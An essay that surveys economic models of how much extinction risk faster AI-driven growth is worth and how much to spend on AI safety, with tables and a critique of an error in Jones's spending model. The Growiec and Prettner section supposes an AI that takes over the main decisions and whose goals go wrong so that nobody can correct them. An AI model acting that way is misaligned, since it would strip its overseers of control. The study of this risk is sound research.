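Jones values a year of life at six years' consumption. He bases this on figures from American agencies, which value a 40-year-old's remaining life at about $10 million, or $250,000 for each of 40 years. Consumption per person is about $40,000 a year. The ratio of a year's value to annual consumption, v, rises as people get richer, because extra goods lose value faster than extra years do. With θ at 2 and consumption c set to 1 today, v is 7c − 1.

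In consumption units, a year of life is worth u(c) × c^θ, where u(c) is well-being. When consumption rises by 1%, c^θ rises by θ% and u(c) by 1/v%. The payoff sensitivity of survival is therefore

b = θ + 1/v

This is always above θ, so faster growth slightly raises the present value of a future year of life. The table gives values in years of today's consumption, using the benchmark ρ of 1% and θ of 2.

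| Payoff in year 40 | Value today, steady 2% growth | Value today, 50-year hyperbolic path |
|---|---|---|
| One unit of consumption | 0.135 | 0.027 |
| One year of life | 4.39 | 4.56 |

### How much risk is faster growth worth?

Growth and survival conflict if the technology that speeds up growth could also kill everyone. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, which appeared in a journal in 2024, Jones supposes that AI raises growth to 10% a year but brings a yearly extinction risk, δ. Another year of AI raises consumption by a fraction g, and costs a chance δ of losing lives worth v times consumption. Using AI is worthwhile as long as

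δ × v < g

If δ is 1%, people should stop when v reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on θ.

| θ | Rise in consumption before stopping | Years of AI growth | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55-fold | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 57% | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.4 | 2% |

If δ is 2%, people should stop using AI when v reaches 5. The average American's v is already 6, so they should not use AI at all. With θ at 2, someone who consumes half as much has a v of only 2.5 and would accept the 2% risk. Jones made up both risk figures to illustrate how much the answer depends on them.

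Jones's richer model replaces the yearly risk with a single chance of extinction when people first deploy AI. Suppose that successful AI immediately makes consumption infinite. With θ at 2, yearly well-being then rises from 6 to its maximum of 7. The effective discount rate is 2%, which consists of 1% for time preference, net of births, and 1% for ordinary mortality. Total welfare per person is

- with infinite consumption, 7/0.02 = 350
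- with steady 2% growth and no AI, 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 325

The gamble breaks even when (1 − p) × 350 = 325, which gives an extinction risk p of 7.1%. Infinite consumption justifies no greater risk because it raises total welfare by only 25, from 325 to 350. If the singularity instead came at the end of the 50-year hyperbolic path, total welfare would be about 332 and the highest acceptable risk would be 2.0%.

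The next table gives Jones's break-even risks, including cases where AI also halves mortality, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| θ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, mortality halves | Infinite consumption, mortality halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

With logarithmic utility (θ = 1), infinite consumption brings infinite well-being, so any risk short of certain extinction is acceptable. Jones finds this conclusion "unappealing".

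Lower mortality matters so much because extra years of life do not lose value the way extra goods do. This calculation treats a death from cancer and a death in an AI catastrophe as equal losses. Jones acknowledges that many people consider a 10% chance of extinction worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, and that counting it as worse would lower the acceptable risks.

The break-even risks also apply only if people must deploy AI now or never. Suppose they could instead wait ten years, with growth continuing at 2%, and then deploy AI safely. If θ is 2 and AI makes consumption infinite, waiting reduces total welfare from 350 to 342, so it is better than deploying immediately at any risk above 2.4%. If AI would also halve mortality, the delay leads to more deaths and is worthwhile only if it eliminates a risk above 6.3%. Accepting a 30% risk may therefore be better than giving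 up AI forever, but much worse than a ten-year delay that makes AI safe.

### How much should a country spend on AI safety?

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, takes the development of AI as given and asks how much reducing its existential risk is worth. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. At $10 million per life, eliminating a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over two decades, that is 5% to 6% of GDP a year.

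Money may not eliminate the whole risk, so Jones models how much of it spending removes. His baseline assumes a 1% extinction risk that arrives after ten years. Half of that risk is avoidable, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable part. The baseline also sets θ to 2 and gives no weight to future generations. The table gives his estimates of the best spending level and how they change when one assumption changes.

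| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Extinction risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is avoidable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the avoidable risk | 7.2% |
| Risk arrives after 20 years | 10.2% |
| A future population as large as today's also counts | 29.5% |

Jones also drew values for the main assumptions at random 10 million times, with extinction risks between 0% and 2%. The best spending level averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the draws and zero in 33%.

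These estimates, from the March 2025 version of the paper, appear much too high for the risks assumed. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. In the model, this lowers the extinction risk from 1% to 0.67%, a reduction worth only about $33,000 per person at $10 million per life. The model seems to use ten years of income to calculate the effect of the spending, but only one year to compare its cost with the value of life.

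When both sides use the same unit, the first dollar of spending in the baseline prevents only about 40 cents of expected loss, so the best amount to spend is zero. A tenfold higher risk exactly offsets the unit error, so spending 15.8% of GDP would be right for a 10% risk and 8.3% for a 5% risk, but no spending would be worthwhile for a risk below about 2.4%. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

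The result depends just as much on how effective the spending is, which Jones assumes rather than measures. The first safety projects might achieve far more per dollar than a programme that costs a year's GDP. In a country of 340 million people, spending $1 billion is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least one in 3.4 million. If nobody knows how to measure such a small reduction, that is a good reason to fund the most promising work first, but it does not show that the work would fail.

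### Extinction that comes later

In Jones's models the danger passes quickly, whereas Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also consider AI that causes extinction decades after people lose control of it. Their probability of catastrophe has four parts:

- p₁, the chance that transformative AI arrives
- p₂, the chance that it then takes over the main decisions
- p₃, the chance that its goals conflict with human well-being from the start
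- p₄, the chance that initially good goals go wrong later and nobody can correct them

The total is

p₁ × p₂ × p₃ + p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × p₄

One model measures welfare by adding up discounted well-being in each year, multiplied by the probability that humanity is still alive. In its main example, θ is 1.5, the discount rate on well-being is 3%, and AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year. A planner maximising welfare would accept AI only if the immediate extinction risk were at most 0.28%. If extinction were certain to come eventually, the planner would accept AI only if people had at least 196 years first. If the yearly extinction risk kept rising with the logarithm of consumption, the planner would never accept AI.

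The acceptable risk of 0.28% is far lower than in Jones's results, mainly because Growiec and Prettner place an implausibly high value on life. They set well-being to zero at a subsistence level of consumption, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level. This makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's work. With Jones's value and everything else unchanged, the acceptable risk would be about 16%. With subsistence set at 1/47 of today's consumption, it would be about 9%.

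Growiec and Prettner also calculate how much consumption a planner would give up to eliminate the danger. With θ at 1, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. This result is less sensitive to the value of life, and using Jones's value lowers it only to about 80%. The share is so high because the planner expects 30% growth to continue forever and keeps gaining well-being from it. Even with p₃ and p₄ at 1% each, the planner would give up at least 10% of consumption.

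Growiec and Prettner conclude that society invests far too little in AI safety. They compare the maximum people would pay for complete safety with an estimate that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic AI risks in 2020. The gap is large enough to suggest that good projects lacked money, but people should spend less on research that might not work than they would pay for complete safety.

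### Is there a limit to how good life can get?

Much of the disagreement about acceptable risk is about θ. Most estimates put it above 1, which means that well-being has an upper limit. In slides from November 2025, Jones gives the intuition that people who already live well need more years of life rather than a fourth flat-screen TV.

But those estimates may not hold for people far richer than anyone today. Defenders of a limit can reply that without one, people should accept almost certain extinction for a small chance of infinite wealth.

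Even if consumption stays finite, the acceptable extinction risk depends heavily on θ. Suppose AI immediately raises consumption 100-fold and growth then stops. With Jones's other assumptions, the acceptable risk is 34% if θ is 1 and 7% if θ is 2. The result depends mainly on how much better life would be with 100 times today's consumption.

Growiec and Prettner warn that even if most people are cautious, the decision may fall to a few political leaders or heads of AI companies who are unusually willing to take risks. Competition could also push them to go ahead.

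### How much do future generations count?

Extinction would prevent all later generations from existing, so the size of the loss depends heavily on pure time preference. In Jones's infinite-consumption case with θ at 2, lowering the effective discount rate from 2% to 0.55% cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. As the rate approaches zero, so does the acceptable risk, because people would be risking an endless future for a limited improvement.

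Lower mortality reverses this result. If AI also halves mortality, the acceptable risk at the lower discount rate is 91%. The birth rate in this example stays the same, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster permanently, and a patient planner values the extra people highly. Jones shows that the reversal does not require permanently faster population growth. If the same number of people are born each year and live twice as long, the population doubles, and a planner who does not discount the future would accept a risk of up to 50%.

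Patience still does not justify rushing. In the 91% case, a ten-year delay that made AI safe would be better than deploying it immediately at any risk above about 5%.

Some people give future generations little or no weight, either because they discount later well-being or because they think people who never exist lose nothing. Spending on safety could still be worthwhile for them, since extinction would kill everyone alive. In the corrected version of Jones's spending model, their risk threshold for such spending is 2.4%. Counting a future population as large as today's lowers it to about 0.8%.

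### Does faster growth shorten the danger or create it?

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) argues that stopping growth is not safe if dangerous technologies already exist. Faster progress could bring protective technologies sooner. It also makes people richer, and richer people will give up more consumption for safety. In the earlier example with θ at 2, v in year 40 would be 15 under steady growth and 34 on the hyperbolic path. The yearly risk might therefore rise and then fall, a pattern called an existential risk Kuznets curve.

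Whether acceleration helps depends on the kind of risk. Goff (2025) explains the distinction between a state risk, which lasts as long as technology stays at a given level, and a transition risk, which comes from inventing something new and then disappears. Nuclear war is roughly a state risk, while a dangerous experiment is a transition risk. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), running experiments sooner leaves their total risk unchanged unless the danger rises more than proportionally with the pace of experimentation.

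Suppose the yearly extinction risk starts at 0.1% and falls to zero once consumption has risen tenfold. That takes 115 years under steady 2% growth and 45 years on the 50-year hyperbolic path.

| Yearly risk | Total risk, steady growth | Total risk, hyperbolic path |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 11% | 4% |
| Proportional to the growth rate | 11% | 11% |
| Proportional to the growth rate squared | 11% | 36% |

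In the last row's case, if the danger does not end, the total chance of extinction approaches 100% as the singularity nears, because the growth rate rises without limit. Acceleration therefore reduces the risk when most of the danger comes from existing technologies, and increases it when progress outpaces people's ability to test new ones.

Critics doubt that wealth would end the danger. *Summary: High risk, low reward* reports the philosopher David Thorstad's objection that an earlier version of the model makes risk depend on consumption, whereas the most worrying risks probably come from technology. Carl Shulman, quoted in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, criticizes the model for treating safety policy as a single decision made for the whole world. Rival countries and companies might keep taking risks they would all prefer to avoid.

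In their 2024 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that acceleration can increase risk if policy fails badly enough or if acceleration is itself dangerous. They can also argue that spending less time at each level of technology reduces state risks, even if greater wealth does nothing to reduce them. But their argument is about acceleration that affects all technologies equally. A growth explosion driven by AI would speed up the most dangerous technology first, unless people also used AI to speed up safety research.

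The size of the risk can matter more than any of these arguments. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2024) weighs the benefits of faster science against the danger of engineered pandemics. It uses forecasts from a tournament in which subject experts debated superforecasters, people with a strong record of short-term prediction. Even after the debate, the experts' forecasts implied a yearly extinction risk about 140 times as high as the superforecasters'. With the experts' figures, in one version of the model, it is better not to accelerate science if the long-run future is worth more than 100 years of current welfare. With the superforecasters' figures, the future would have to be worth vastly more for the extinction risk to outweigh the gains in health and income.
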